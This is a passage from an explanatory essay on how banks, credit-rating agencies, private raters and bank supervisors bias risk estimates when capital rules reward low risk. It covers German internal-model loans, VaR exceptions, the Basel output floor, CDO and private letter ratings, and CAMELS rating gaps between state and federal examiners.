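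It is less clear that the low VaR caused the loss. The office breached its risk limits and warning levels more than 330 times in the first four months of 2012, but the traders kept buying. Early that year, another of the bank's risk measures showed a possible twelve-month loss of $6.3 billion, very close to the actual loss, but one of the office's risk managers called the figure "garbage". A correct VaR would have kept the office in breach of one more limit, but the bank might have raised that limit again.

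### German loans under internal models and under fixed rules

JPMorgan's error became public because the loss was so large. To find out whether banks underestimate risk more generally, researchers need data on ordinary loans from many banks, some with a capital requirement that depends on the bank's own risk estimate and some without.

After Basel II, German banks moved to internal models in stages. *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2015) used detailed records of individual loans from this period. The default estimates that banks used for regulation were too low by 0.5 to 1 percentage points. Loans made under internal models also defaulted more often and lost more money than the banks' other loans, although their risk weights were significantly lower. In the worked example, halving the probability of default from 1% to 0.5% is an error of half a percentage point,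 which is the bottom of the German range.

*Risk weights, lending, and financial stability*, a related study based on the German credit register, found that banks did not underestimate the default probabilities of loans still under the traditional approach, where a lower estimate did not reduce the capital requirement. If the cause had been a general failure to foresee the financial crisis of 2007–2009, those estimates should have been too low as well.

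The pattern could also arise if banks' estimates are unbiased when they make them. Every model overestimates some borrowers' risk and underestimates others'. If a low PD reduces the capital a bank must hold against a loan, the bank will tend to lend more to borrowers with low PDs, who will disproportionately include those whose risk the model happens to underestimate. The German register gives some support to this explanation, since banks with internal models adjusted their lending more closely to their PDs than other banks did. The capital rule would still cause the pattern, but by changing which loans banks make rather than by distorting the ratings.

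*The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* also reports that banks charged higher interest on loans made under internal models. If the banks had simply believed the models, they would have had no reason to charge more for loans that looked safer. The higher rates suggest that loan officers recognised a risk missing from the regulatory estimates. This evidence is indirect, because interest rates also depend on other factors, such as how easily a borrower can switch banks, but it is among the better evidence in this field that banks knew more than they reported.

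Banks also chose, with their supervisors' agreement, the order in which they moved their portfolios, so the two groups of loans may have differed in ways the researchers could not see. Behn and colleagues published the final version in the *Journal of Finance* in 2022.

### Several banks' estimates for the same borrower

When a company wants a very large loan, several banks often lend together in a syndicate. Each bank makes its own estimate of the probability that the company will default. They are all assessing the same borrower, so differences between borrowers cannot explain why their estimates differ.

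Plosser and Santos (2014), in *Banks' Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models*, compared such estimates and found that banks with less capital reported lower risk. Across whole portfolios, PDs differed between banks by up to one percentage point. That is as large as the top of the German range, but the German figure compares estimates with actual defaults rather than with other banks' estimates.

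A bank with a permanently optimistic culture might hold little capital and also make low risk estimates, without either causing the other. Plosser and Santos controlled for this with bank fixed effects, which remove each bank's usual level of optimism and leave only its changes over time. The relationship between low capital and low estimates remained. *Banks' incentives and inconsistent risk models*, the published version of their study, reports that it was also stronger for large, risky and opaque loans. This is what we would expect from banks with an incentive to save capital, because underestimating risk saves the most capital on large and risky loans, and opaque loans are the hardest for a supervisor to check.

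Banks can also disagree honestly about a borrower's risk, because they use different models and some have better private information than others. In *Banking on Disagreement*, Jin, Kleymenova and colleagues studied the default probabilities that syndicate lenders report to the Federal Reserve, and linked the disagreements to both of these differences as well as to incentives. But private information would explain Plosser and Santos's findings only if banks tended to receive unusually good news about their borrowers when they were short of capital, which is unlikely.

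The syndicate comparison can miss underestimates of risk because every lender in it bears the cost of its own rating. If all of them lowered their risk estimates by the same amount, the comparison would show no difference between them. Behn and colleagues used actual defaults, which can reveal an error that all the banks share.

### Trading losses and weak banks

A bank can check an estimate of trading risk much sooner than an estimate of loan risk, because it learns its trading profit or loss every evening. A day when the loss exceeds the VaR is called an exception. With a 99% VaR and 63 trading days in a quarter, a bank that estimates accurately should average 0.63 exceptions a quarter, however risky its trades are.

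Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng (2017), in *The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk*, collected VaRs and exceptions from some of the largest banks in the United States, Europe and Canada between 2002 and 2013. The main sample has 497 observations, each covering one bank for one quarter.

| Period | Average exceptions per bank per quarter |
|---|---|
| Expected with an accurate 99% VaR | 0.63 |
| 2002–2006 | 0.09 |
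| 2007–2009 | 1.52 |
| 2010–2013 | 0.15 |
| Whole sample | 0.54 |

The average for the whole sample is close to what accurate estimates would produce, but these banks overstated their trading risk considerably in the calm years. The low VaRs were concentrated in the crisis, when an underestimate was most dangerous and new capital was hardest to raise.

A model that adjusts slowly could produce the same pattern without any bad intent. If it relies on several years of past prices, it will overstate risk after markets calm down and understate it when they become volatile. Begley and colleagues therefore compared banks within the same quarter, to remove shocks that hit every bank, and compared each bank with its own average, to remove lasting differences in skill. When a bank's equity capital fell by one standard deviation, it had 1.17 more exceptions in the following quarter, over twice the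 sample average.

Some banks' models may have become less accurate just as their capital fell. A bank with large holdings of mortgage securities, for instance, could have lost capital in 2008 while its losses on those securities repeatedly exceeded its model's estimates. The results held when Begley and colleagues controlled for exposure to mortgage securities and for each bank's earlier exceptions.

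They also compared banks on either side of a threshold in the rules. Supervisors count a bank's exceptions over the past year. Up to four puts the bank in the green zone, five to nine in the yellow zone, and ten or more in the red zone. Entering the yellow zone brings extra scrutiny and a higher capital charge. A green bank near the line therefore has a strong reason to avoid another exception by reporting a cautious VaR, whereas a bank that has just crossed it already faces much of the penalty. Banks just above the line had almost five times as many exceptions in the next quarter as banks just below it, although a model's quality should not change abruptly between four exceptions and five.

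This comparison is persuasive but not conclusive, because exceptions tend to cluster. A bank with five in the past year may be in the middle of a bad period that a bank with four has avoided. But the link between low capital and later exceptions was also stronger just above the threshold, which clustering alone would not obviously explain.

The relationship was stronger in banks where trading was a larger part of the business, after the bank's share price fell, and when the whole financial system was under stress. A bank's VaR should rise after markets have been volatile, but it rose less in banks that were short of capital. These banks may have underreported risk by choosing milder assumptions about volatility. Sizova, using a larger hand-collected data set, also found evidence that banks underreport risk.

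### Why the penalty for exceptions may not deter a bank

The zones are meant to penalize banks for understating VaR. Under the rules of that period, a bank's required capital for trading was its ten-day 99% VaR multiplied by a number that rose from 3 in the green zone to 4 in the red zone. A bank with five exceptions had a multiplier of 3.4.

If a bank's daily results follow a normal distribution and it reports a VaR about 12% too low, its losses will exceed the VaR on 2% of days instead of 1%, or about five times in a year of 250 trading days. The bank still has a 44% chance of having four exceptions or fewer and staying in the green zone. If it has exactly five, the multiplier rises by 13%, which makes its capital requirement almost the same as it would have been with an accurate VaR. The requirement ends up higher only if the bank has six or more exceptions, and even then the increase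 comes later, perhaps when capital is easier to raise. This calculation leaves out the compliance costs of being in the yellow zone.

Supervisors can't simply make the penalty much harsher, because a bank with a perfectly accurate VaR has an 11% chance of five or more exceptions in a year. The test is much better at detecting large distortions. Under the same assumptions, a bank that halved its VaR would have about 30 exceptions a year.

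### The argument for internal models

If banks skew their risk estimates, regulators could go back to fixed weights. Defenders of internal models reply that fixed weights leave out most of what a bank knows. Plosser and Santos note in slides that people praised Basel I for giving banks a common standard but questioned the simplicity of its weights.

The objection is serious because fixed weights give a bank a reason to prefer riskier borrowers, who pay more interest while requiring the same capital. Under the old fixed weight, a $100 million loan to a company required $8 million of capital whether the company's chance of default was 0.1% or 5%. Under the Basel II formula, with the other details as in the earlier example, the loan requires $2.4 million for the safer company and $12 million for the riskier one. A bank can't fudge the level under fixed weights, but it takes on more of the hazard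 that the level is supposed to measure.

Internal models can be useful even when they are biased. If a bank halves every PD, it will hold too little capital but will still know which borrowers are most likely to default. The closer connection between PDs and lending in Germany suggests that the models influenced banks' choices, as the Basel Committee intended.

However, the studies also found problems with the ranking. German loans under internal models had lower risk weights than loans under fixed rules but defaulted more, so the weights ranked the two groups in the wrong order. Plosser and Santos found that weakly capitalised banks' estimates were worse at explaining loan prices, which suggests that those estimates contained less information. A model can in principle track risk much better than a flat rule, but it is least likely to do so at the banks that most need the capital.

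### A floor under modelled capital

The Basel Committee settled on a compromise in 2017. Banks may keep many of their models, but they must also calculate their risk-weighted total with the regulators' standard weights. Under a limit called the output floor, the modelled total can't count for less than 72.5% of the standard one. The committee also stopped banks from estimating their own loss rates on loans to large companies and raised the lowest PD they may use for a company from 0.03% to 0.05%.

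If a bank holds only loans like the one in the worked example, the standard weight requires $8 million for each, so the floor is $5.8 million. With an honest PD of 1%, the bank needs $7.4 million per loan and the floor has no effect. Without the floor, halving the PD would reduce this to $5.6 million, and halving it again to $4.0 million, but with the floor the bank needs $5.8 million in both cases. The bank can still save $1.6 million per loan by underestimating the risk, but no more.

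The floor also affects honest banks. If the borrowers really have a 0.1% chance of default, the formula requires $2.4 million and the floor more than doubles it. Such a bank could replace some safe loans with riskier ones without needing more capital, which brings back part of the problem with fixed weights. Because the floor applies to the bank's total, a low estimate in one portfolio can also go uncorrected if the estimates elsewhere are high. The standard weights are also subject to pressure, since in many countries they depend partly on grades from credit-rating agencies.

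The European Union began applying the floor in January 2025 at 50%. The floor is 55% in 2026 and will reach 72.5% in 2030, with temporary relief for some mortgages and for companies without a credit rating. British regulators have postponed their version more than once. It is due to start at 60% on 1 January 2027 and reach 72.5% in 2030.

The United States has long had a stricter floor for its largest banks under the Collins amendment, part of the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010. These banks calculate their capital ratios with both their own models and the standard method, and must meet the more demanding result, so a low PD cannot take them below the standard requirement. Regulators cannot remove the floor by rewriting their own rules, because it is set by statute.

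A bank that can't reduce its capital by lowering an estimate still has a reason to argue for a lower standard weight. In March 2026 the three federal banking agencies issued proposals that replaced a disputed 2023 plan (R Street Institute, *Basel Capital Proposals Are Getting a Much-Needed Update*, 2026). The proposals set no deadline for putting the new rules into effect (Bautzer and Wilkes, *One thing missing from US Basel III proposal*, 2026). On 18 June five trade groups asked the agencies to change them, which PYMNTS's *Banking Groups Push to Reduce Basel Proposal Capital Charges* (2026) describes as an effort to lower the charges. Such arguments at least take place in public, where people who don't bear the cost can answer them.

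In a summary of their research, Behn and colleagues argue that Basel III still relies too heavily on models and adds complexity, and that simpler, more transparent rules would do more for financial stability. Their German data support the criticism of the models better than they support this remedy, because the data do not show how banks would change their lending if every loan went back to a fixed risk weight.

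## Credit ratings that the rated party pays for

If banks underestimate their own risks, regulators could rely on an outside rater instead. Credit-rating agencies such as Moody's, S&P and Fitch grade bonds that they don't own, so they lose nothing directly when a rule makes a low grade expensive. The grades run from AAA down to C or D in steps called notches, and those from BBB− upwards count as investment grade. A high grade means a low hazard level, so a grade that is too high understates the hazard. A low grade raises costs for the issuer, which borrows by selling the bond and has to pay more interest, and for the bank or insurer that owns the bond, which has to hold more capital against it.

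American regulators began writing these grades into rules in the 1930s. In 1936 they barred banks from buying bonds that the agencies' manuals classed as speculative, and insurance regulators also came to rely on grades. In 1975 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) let securities firms hold less capital against highly rated bonds if an agency it recognised had issued the grade. The SEC later limited how much low-rated debt money market funds could hold.

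At first, investors paid for the ratings by subscribing to the agencies' manuals. The agencies began charging issuers in 1970, according to *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis*, a US Senate subcommittee's report, though S&P did not do so for corporate bonds until 1974. One common explanation is that photocopiers let investors read the ratings without subscribing. Because issuers now pay, they can choose their rater and go to another if they expect a low grade. Defenders of this arrangement usually argue that an agency depends on its reputation. If bonds it rated AAA keep defaulting, they say, investors will ignore its ratings and issuers will have no reason to pay for them.

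### When a rule rewards the grade itself

*Rating Agencies in the Face of Regulation* (Harris, Opp and Opp, 2010) explains how a rule can remove this restraint. The full model, published in 2013, assumes that investors understand the agency's incentives, so an inflated grade fools no one.

When no regulation depends on ratings, investors value a rating only for the information it contains. An agency that rated every bond AAA would provide no information and could charge nothing, so agencies have to investigate. But if a rule lets banks and insurers hold less capital against AAA bonds, the rating saves them money whether or not the bond is safe, and they will pay more for AAA bonds. The issuer receives the higher price and passes some of it to the agency as a fee. The agency can then earn money by giving a high rating to a bad bond, even if everyone suspects that the bond is bad.

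A simplified version with invented numbers shows when the agency stops investigating. Half of the bonds are good and create $4 million of value each, while the other half are bad and destroy $6 million each. Investigating a bond costs $500,000 and always reveals whether it is good or bad. The agency can charge issuers the full value that a high grade creates.

| Regulatory advantage of a high grade | Agency's average profit per bond if it investigates | If it gives every bond a high grade |
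|---|---|---|
| None | $1.5 million | Nothing, because nobody would buy |
| $4 million | $3.5 million | $3 million |
| $6 million | $4.5 million | $5 million |

Let *y* be the regulatory advantage, *L* the loss on a bad bond, *c* the cost of investigating one bond and *b* the share of bonds that are bad. The agency stops investigating when

*y* > *L* − *c*/*b*,

which here means an advantage of more than $5 million. If the bonds are harder to analyse and an investigation costs $1.5 million, the cut-off falls to $3 million. Ratings of complicated securities should therefore be the first to lose their value.

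In the full model, the agency also decides how hard to investigate. Below the cut-off, a rule can make ratings either more or less accurate, because it increases the cost of wrongly rejecting a good bond but reduces the cost of passing a bad one. Either way, the volume of highly rated bonds rises. The argument doesn't depend on the issuer paying, since an insurer would also pay for a high grade that lets it hold less capital.

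### What a grade is worth and how agencies adjusted it

Kisgen and Strahan (2010), in *Do Regulations Based on Credit Ratings Affect a Firm's Cost of Capital?*, tested the first step of this argument. In February 2003 the SEC recognised a fourth rating agency, the Canadian firm DBRS, so its ratings began to count under regulations based on credit ratings. DBRS already rated many of the companies, and recognition added no information about them, but their bond yields still moved in the direction of the DBRS rating. A DBRS rating one notch better than the other agencies' cut the cost of borrowing by 0.39 percentage points, or $390,000 a year on $100 million of debt.

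The effect on yields came mainly from cases where the DBRS rating was better than the others. If recognition had simply persuaded investors to take DBRS more seriously, a worse DBRS rating should have raised yields. The effect was also larger near the boundary of investment grade, where many rules apply. This is good evidence that borrowers gain from a grade's legal status, though it does not show that any agency inflated a grade.

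The best-known evidence of inflated ratings comes from collateralised debt obligations (CDOs). A CDO holds a pool of debt, such as mortgage-linked bonds, and sells claims on it in layers called tranches. The lowest tranche absorbs the first losses, so the top tranche can get an AAA rating even if the pool is risky. The larger the AAA tranche, the more money the deal's arrangers can raise cheaply.

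Griffin and Tang (2012), in *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?*, compared the AAA tranches that a leading agency approved for 916 CDOs with those its own main model supported. In their working paper, which covers deals from 1997 to 2007, the approved tranches were on average 12.1% larger. The deals that did worst in the model received the largest upward adjustments.

The CDO deals with larger adjustments later suffered more severe downgrades, which suggests that the model was closer to the truth than the adjusted ratings, although analysts may have known something it left out, such as the skill of a CDO's manager. Griffin and Tang could not explain the adjustments by the other factors they considered likely. However, the comparison can't separate the two sources of pressure, because arrangers paid for the ratings and buyers often needed an AAA to satisfy a rule.

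Competition between agencies seems to have added to the pressure. *Rating Shopping or Catering?* finds that agencies adjusted CDO ratings upwards when a competitor used more lenient assumptions. AAA tranches rated by both Moody's and S&P also defaulted more often than those rated by only one of them, so a second rating from an agency competing for the same fees gave investors little protection.

The evidence on ordinary company bonds is less clear. Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How Did Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, studied the growth of Fitch as a third major agency. As Fitch gained market share, Moody's and S&P gave higher ratings, and those ratings became worse at predicting defaults. But Fitch did not enter industries at random, and Bae, Kang and Wang (2015) found that the link between its market share and higher ratings disappeared once they accounted for unobserved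 differences between industries.

S&P began charging issuers later than Moody's did, and this delay provides cleaner evidence that who pays affects ratings. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compared the two agencies' grades for the same bonds. While Moody's charged issuers and S&P still charged investors, S&P gave lower grades. After S&P switched in 1974, its grades rose to match Moody's, and the increase was concentrated in bonds that would bring larger fees or had weaker credit. The SEC's new capital rule arrived at almost the same time, but it applied to both agencies, so it cannot easily explain why the gap closed.

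### Replacing ratings after the financial crisis

After the crisis, Congress did more about the rules than about who pays. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 told federal agencies to remove credit ratings from their regulations and find other standards of creditworthiness. The Senate had also voted for a board that would assign agencies to complex securities, so that issuers would pay but not choose. The final act only ordered a study, and the SEC never created the board. (A randomised trial in Gujarat tested a similar change with pollution auditors.)

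The replacements for credit ratings also have drawbacks. Federal regulators now expect a bank to judge for itself whether a bond's issuer can repay. As with internal models, this returns the decision to the party that bears the cost of a high-risk rating. For capital requirements, regulators rely more on fixed weights and formulas, which can miss differences in risk.

The federal ban does not bind the state regulators who oversee American insurers. These regulators coordinate through the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC). In 2009 and 2010 the NAIC stopped using ratings for many mortgage securities and instead hired two investment firms, PIMCO and BlackRock, to estimate the losses. The issuers neither chose nor paid these firms.

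In *Regulatory Reform and Risk-Taking*, Becker and Opp (2013) thought the new estimates avoided the problems of the old ratings. But the NAIC had also changed how it set capital requirements from risk estimates. Insurers now needed capital mainly for expected losses they had not yet written off, with almost no extra for unexpected ones. By 2012 the requirement for these securities was under $4 billion, compared with about $19 billion under the old system. Later research by Becker and colleagues, summarised in *Giving Life to Private (Rated) Credit* (Gschossmann, Li and colleagues, 2026), found that insurers became more likely to keep mortgage securities after a downgrade, especially if they were short of capital.

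The NAIC had a respectable reason for leniency, since higher capital requirements could have forced insurers to sell into a collapsing market. But it weakened the obligation attached to the rating at the same time as it replaced the rater. A more accurate estimate of risk can't protect policyholders if the formula that uses it requires too little capital.

### Private ratings held by life insurers

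For most other bonds, insurance regulators kept using the agencies' ratings. The NAIC automatically converts an agency's rating into a regulatory grade for roughly 80% of the fixed-income securities that US insurers hold, according to SFA's *Private Ratings in Focus as Private Credit Market Grows* (2025). If a bond has no public rating, an insurer can either ask the NAIC's Securities Valuation Office to grade it or use a private letter rating, which an agency shows only to the issuer and certain investors. A private rating carries the same capital charge as an equivalent public one.

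In 2021 the NAIC replaced six broad grades with twenty narrow ones. Before the change, the basic capital charge was 0.39% for every bond from AAA to A−. Afterwards it was 0.16% for AAA and 1.02% for A−, so an insurer with $100 million of A− bonds needed $1.02 million of capital for them instead of $390,000. The reform was meant to discourage insurers from buying the riskiest bonds within each grade, but it also let them save capital by getting a bond's rating raised a single notch.

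Gschossmann and colleagues report that private letter ratings covered about 5% of life insurers' bonds at the end of 2020 and 10.4% at the end of 2024. By 2025 these privately rated bonds were worth $478 billion, according to *Market Knows Best*, a Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago working paper by Drexler and Polacek (2026).

In 2024, NAIC analysts compared private ratings with the regulators' own grades. In 2023, 109 securities moved from a Securities Valuation Office grade to a private rating. About 97% of them received a better grade, and the average difference was 2.74 notches, according to ThinkAdvisor's *Private Asset Graders Might Be Easy Graders* (2024). The DESK's *Rules & Ratings* reports that the gap was 3.01 notches at small agencies and 1.9 at large ones, and that 17 securities moved up to investment grade.

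The regulator's Securities Valuation Office provides a second measurement by a rater that does not bear the cost of holding capital, but the sample is far from random. Insurers have little reason to replace the office's grade with a worse one, so nearly all the securities that switched to agency ratings would have received better grades even if the agencies were honest. The office may also be too strict, since it doesn't pay for excess capital.

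Honest agencies can still produce inflated ratings if customers choose among them. Suppose three agencies' grades for a bond are right on average, with normally distributed errors that have a standard deviation of one notch. A customer who gets all three grades and uses the best will have a grade about 0.85 notches too high on average. Chubu Electric's staff exploited the same kind of variation when they picked among batches of simulated earthquakes.

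The NAIC took the comparison off its website in May 2025. It said that the report needed editorial work to clarify the analysis and that people could misconstrue it, but did not say that the figures were wrong (NAIC 2025).

### Separating the payer from the rule

Gschossmann and colleagues avoided much of the selection problem by comparing bonds from the same issuer in the same quarter. Privately rated bonds had capital charges about 1.9 percentage points lower than comparable publicly rated bonds. Yet within the same grade, privately rated bonds yielded about 0.95 percentage points more. Some of that premium could compensate buyers for holding bonds that are hard to sell, but we would also expect a premium if buyers recognised risks that the grade didn't reflect, as in the model by Harris and colleagues.

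Gschossmann and colleagues also used the 2021 reform to test the effect of the rule. Insurers whose existing bonds faced a larger increase in capital charges then bought more privately rated bonds, particularly if they were short of capital. Before the reform, their purchases had shown no sign of diverging from those of other insurers. The extra purchases were of bonds with private ratings, including some that were sold publicly, and not of privately sold bonds with public ratings. This suggests that the insurers wanted the private rating more than the private investment. When the researchers corrected for inflated grades, about half of the apparent improvement in the safety of the insurers' portfolios disappeared.

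Drexler and Polacek treat private letter ratings as paid for by the investor. Earlier research had found that investor-paid ratings were stricter, as S&P's were before 1974. But insurers can hold less capital against bonds with better ratings, so they have their own reason to want leniency. Using defaults between 2020 and 2025, Drexler and Polacek estimated that private ratings were one notch too high overall and three notches too high among investment-grade bonds. They attributed a substantial part of the privately rated bonds' extra yield to the difficulty of selling them, so an estimate based on yields alone would have overstated the ratings inflation.

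The separation is imperfect because issuers and underwriters also pay for some private ratings. Even so, given the insurance evidence, charging investors is unlikely to solve the problem while their capital requirements still depend on the rating. The older evidence from S&P suggests that who pays separately affects ratings, so removing the capital rule might not be enough either.

### The international warning and the agencies' reply

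Aquilina, Garavito and colleagues (2025) warned about private ratings in *The transformation of the life insurance industry*. The Bank for International Settlements, which is owned by central banks, published the paper in October 2025, but the views are the authors' own. They reported that 23% of the investments of insurers linked to private equity firms relied on private letter ratings, compared with 8% at other insurers. They argued that secrecy prevents outsiders from checking the ratings and makes it easier to shop for a lenient one. They added that smaller agencies, which issue most of these ratings, may have a commercial reason to be generous.

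KBRA, an agency active in this market, denies that its private ratings are more lenient. Its *Private Credit* (2026) says that the company uses the same methods, scales and committees for public and private ratings, and that only the distribution differs. This answers the charge of a separate, softer procedure, but customers can still shop for ratings by choosing a consistently lenient agency or going elsewhere when they dislike a grade.

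KBRA replied in more detail to *Rating Without Market Discipline* (2026), a study by Li, Oh and Ricciardi of Columbia Business School. They found that insurers wrote down privately rated bonds more often than publicly rated bonds of the same grade, and estimated that the private ratings were inflated by roughly two notches or more. According to Institutional Investor, they concluded that life insurers may need up to $4.5 billion more capital.

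Cox, Giacone and Halverstadt (2026), writing for KBRA, object that an accounting write-down is neither a default nor a test of a rating. The study counts tiny and huge write-downs the same and does not identify which agency rated each bond. Its strongest results come from bonds below investment grade, which make up about a tenth of the privately rated total, yet its capital estimate lowers every private rating by two notches. Even with that assumption, they calculate that the extra capital is about $4 billion, or 0.5% of what the industry holds.

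These criticisms of the estimate are reasonable, but Drexler and Polacek's later results weaken two of them, because they used defaults and found the most inflation among investment-grade bonds. Defaults are rare, though, so their estimates are uncertain too. The 0.5% figure is reassuring about the industry as a whole but less so about individual insurers, since some rely on private ratings far more than others. KBRA and Fitch, a competitor that cited the NAIC's withdrawn comparison, both have an obvious interest in the answer.

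The NAIC still uses the ratings but is now trying to check them. *How Insurance Regulators Ensure Insurers Have Enough Money to Pay Claims* (Sonnichsen, Oppenheim and Dunne, 2026) acknowledges that any federally recognised agency can apply to have its ratings count, which leaves insurance regulators relying on agencies "with no oversight". Under a new procedure, the Securities Valuation Office can flag a rating that looks unreasonable, request documents and do its own analysis. A group of state regulators then votes on whether to set the rating aside. *NAIC targets $1.2 trillion in insurer private credit with tighter solvency rules* (Rodriguez, 2026) reports further checks on ratings and valuations.

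The Securities Valuation Office can ask for a rating's removal only if its own grade differs by at least three notches. The threshold allows for honest disagreement and saves staff time, and the NAIC says it will reserve the power for the most egregious cases. But the average gap in the NAIC's 2023 comparison was 2.74 notches, so a bond with that gap would have kept its private rating. The procedure was due to start in January 2026, but KBRA reported in June that the NAIC had delayed it.

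## Ratings that bank supervisors give

Bank supervisors are public officials, so unlike credit-rating agencies they don't have to win customers. A harsh grade harms the bank rather than the supervisor. But it can also hurt local borrowers and employees, and a supervisor who works for the state government may be held responsible for that. In the United States, state and federal supervisors take turns grading many of the same banks, so researchers can compare their grades directly.

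### The CAMELS rating

Supervisors sum up each examination of a bank in a confidential CAMELS rating, named after its six components: capital adequacy, asset quality, management, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk. Examiners read the bank's documents, review its loans and meet its managers. They grade each component, and the bank as a whole, from 1 (best) to 5 (worst). An overall rating of 1 or 2 means they have few or no concerns, and a bank rated 4 or 5 is called a "problem bank".

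A worse grade can raise the price of a bank's deposit insurance and make it harder to merge, open branches, borrow from the Federal Reserve (the Fed) or join government support programmes. Supervisors may also demand a written promise to fix the problems, issue a formal order or remove senior managers. If the bank closes or a larger bank from another state buys it, the area may lose jobs and a lender.

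### Two supervisors for the same bank

About 80% of American commercial banks have state charters. Each of these banks has a state supervisor and a federal one, either the Fed or the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC). A 1994 law led the two supervisors to take turns examining each bank, usually every 12 or 18 months, so that it would not face two examinations in the same year. Only banks rated 1 or 2 at their last examination are included in this rotation.

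*Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2013) used this rotation to study about 45,000 ratings of 6,626 banks between 1996 and 2010. A bank can normally change its supervisor by changing its charter, so a simple comparison could mistake differences between banks for differences between supervisors. The rotation largely avoids this problem because a fixed schedule determines who examines a bank next, regardless of the bank's condition.

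Federal examiners rated the same bank 0.095 points worse on average than state examiners did, equivalent to about one federal examination in ten ending a full grade worse. The gap appeared in all six components of the rating. It was largest for management (0.119 points), where examiners have the most discretion, and smallest for liquidity (0.057 points).

| Change in a bank's overall rating | By federal examiners | By state examiners |
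|---|---|---|
| Downgrades | 3,665 (62%) | 2,281 (38%) |
| Downgrades to 3, 4 or 5 | 1,886 (69%) | 844 (31%) |
| Upgrades | 1,332 (45%) | 1,619 (55%) |

The banks' own accounts also changed with the supervisor. After a federal examination they reported slightly more bad loans, more capital and lower profits. An examiner's visit doesn't make borrowers less reliable, so the banks were probably recognising losses they had previously left out. Their loan growth did not slow significantly.

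### Which supervisor was right

The association of state bank supervisors, CSBS (2012), objected that the researchers presumed the harsher rating was the correct one. The gap alone does not show which rating was correct, so Agarwal and colleagues also looked at what happened to the banks. The gap was wider in states where more banks failed and where the FDIC sold troubled banks' assets at larger discounts. When the researchers put all their measures into one calculation, the gap was no longer linked to failures, but it was still linked to the discounts and to the share of problem banks.

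They also found that a bank was more likely to become a problem bank if federal examiners had graded it more harshly than state examiners in the past. A one-standard-deviation increase in this gap raised the likelihood by 40%, even after they allowed for the bank's average rating. This result is partly circular, because a problem bank is defined as one that supervisors have graded 4 or 5. The asset discounts avoid this circularity but compare whole states, which differ in many other ways. Together, the two results are moderate evidence that state examiners were too lenient, rather than that federal examiners were too strict.

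State officials also argued that the two sides consult each other throughout. Esther George, then president of the Kansas City Fed, said in *Are State Regulators Too Lax?* (2012) that the rotation mainly determines who signs the report and discusses it with the banker. But consultation should bring the grades closer, so the examiners' independent judgements may have differed more than the study found. California's banking commissioner, Bill Haraf, added that a bank's condition can change between examinations. Amit Seru, one of the researchers, replied that over 15 years such changes should not consistently favour one side.

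Agarwal and colleagues took the state upgrades as a sign that state examiners were undoing federal downgrades. The upgrades are weaker evidence than the difference in downgrades, because a bank that fixes its problems deserves an upgrade, and the next examiner after a federal downgrade would often come from the state.

The researchers also considered whether the rotation might be a sensible division of labour, with a quick state examination between more thorough federal ones. They compared state-chartered banks, before and after the rotation began, with similar banks that had only federal supervisors. Once the rotation began, the state-chartered banks' ratings improved by 0.08 points relative to the others, and these banks reported fewer bad loans. Fewer federal examinations therefore seem to have made supervision more lenient, though banks also saved some money on compliance.

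### Why state examiners were more lenient

State supervisors say they know local conditions better. Agarwal and colleagues accept that this may be an advantage but did not test it separately. Local knowledge should reveal hidden weaknesses as well as hidden strengths, so it doesn't easily explain why state grades were better on average. It also doesn't explain why banks that states had treated more leniently got into trouble more often.

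The local economy had the largest effect on the gap between federal and state grades. The gap was about 50% wider when a state's unemployment rate was one standard deviation higher, and a similar fall in house-price growth widened it by about 20%. State examiners were therefore most lenient relative to federal ones when banks were most likely to need intervention.

One explanation follows from the decision model. A state official sees that a harsh grade might reduce local jobs and lending, but if the bank fails, a national insurance fund covers much of the loss. The official's share of *C* is therefore large and their share of *H* is small, even though they bear neither personally. Leniency in a recession may also be a reasonable attempt to avoid making it worse. WHO's committee had a similar concern about the Congolese economy in 2019.

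A more innocent explanation is that some states had less capable examiners, who missed problems. The gap was wider in states where fewer examiners had long experience and where fewer later found jobs in finance, which the researchers took as a sign of lower skill. According to the abstract of the published version of *Inconsistent Regulators* (2014), differences in resources explain the gap only "to some extent".

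The study found no evidence that corruption explained the gap. The gap did not vary with standard measures of corruption in each state, and examiners who more often moved into finance were stricter, when one would expect them to be more lenient if they were courting future employers.

Pressure from fees is harder to rule out. State departments charge the banks they supervise, while the Fed and the FDIC charge nothing for these examinations. State examiners were especially lenient towards larger banks, which pay higher fees, but these banks also employ more people and are harder to understand. Seru acknowledged in 2012 that he had no conclusive evidence that state examiners were protecting their budgets.

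Federal supervisors can be lenient too, as officials were in the delayed shutdown of the Davis-Besse reactor. The Conference of State Bank Supervisors (CSBS) pointed to an FDIC board meeting in November 2008 about a rescue of Citigroup. The bank still had a 3 for liquidity, although its national banks were running out of cash and their federal supervisor was close to having to shut them. John Dugan, the head of that supervisor, explained that the 3 was the rating Citigroup was expected to have after the rescue. Sheila Bair, the FDIC's chairman, replied that her agency did not rate other banks that way. CSBS wanted to deflect criticism from its members, but it was quoting the FDIC's own minutes. The exchange does not reveal the supervisor's motive for the rating.

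### The Fed's new definition of "well managed"

The Fed uses a separate system for the parent companies of large banks, mostly those with assets of at least $100 billion. It grades their capital, their liquidity, and their governance and controls. The four grades are Broadly Meets Expectations, Conditionally Meets Expectations, Deficient-1 and Deficient-2. A Deficient-1 grade means that weaknesses put the company's ability to stay safe and sound "at significant risk".

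These grades determine whether the Fed considers a company "well managed". According to the Fed's notice in the Federal Register (2025), companies with this status can make certain acquisitions and enter new businesses without prior approval if each of their banks is also well managed. Losing the status can therefore limit a company's growth.

On 5 November 2025 the Fed's governors voted six to one to change the definition, according to Sullivan & Cromwell (2025). The new rule took effect on 16 January 2026.

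| Grades for the three areas | Old rule | New rule |
|---|---|---|
| All Conditionally Meets or better | Well managed | Well managed |
| One Deficient-1, the others Conditionally Meets or better | Not well managed | Well managed |
| Two or more Deficient-1 | Not well managed | Not well managed |
| Any Deficient-2 | Not well managed | Not well managed |

This is a redefined threshold, since a company can gain the better label without improving anything. The Fed also stopped presuming that a Deficient-1 rating would lead to enforcement action, and now decides case by case.

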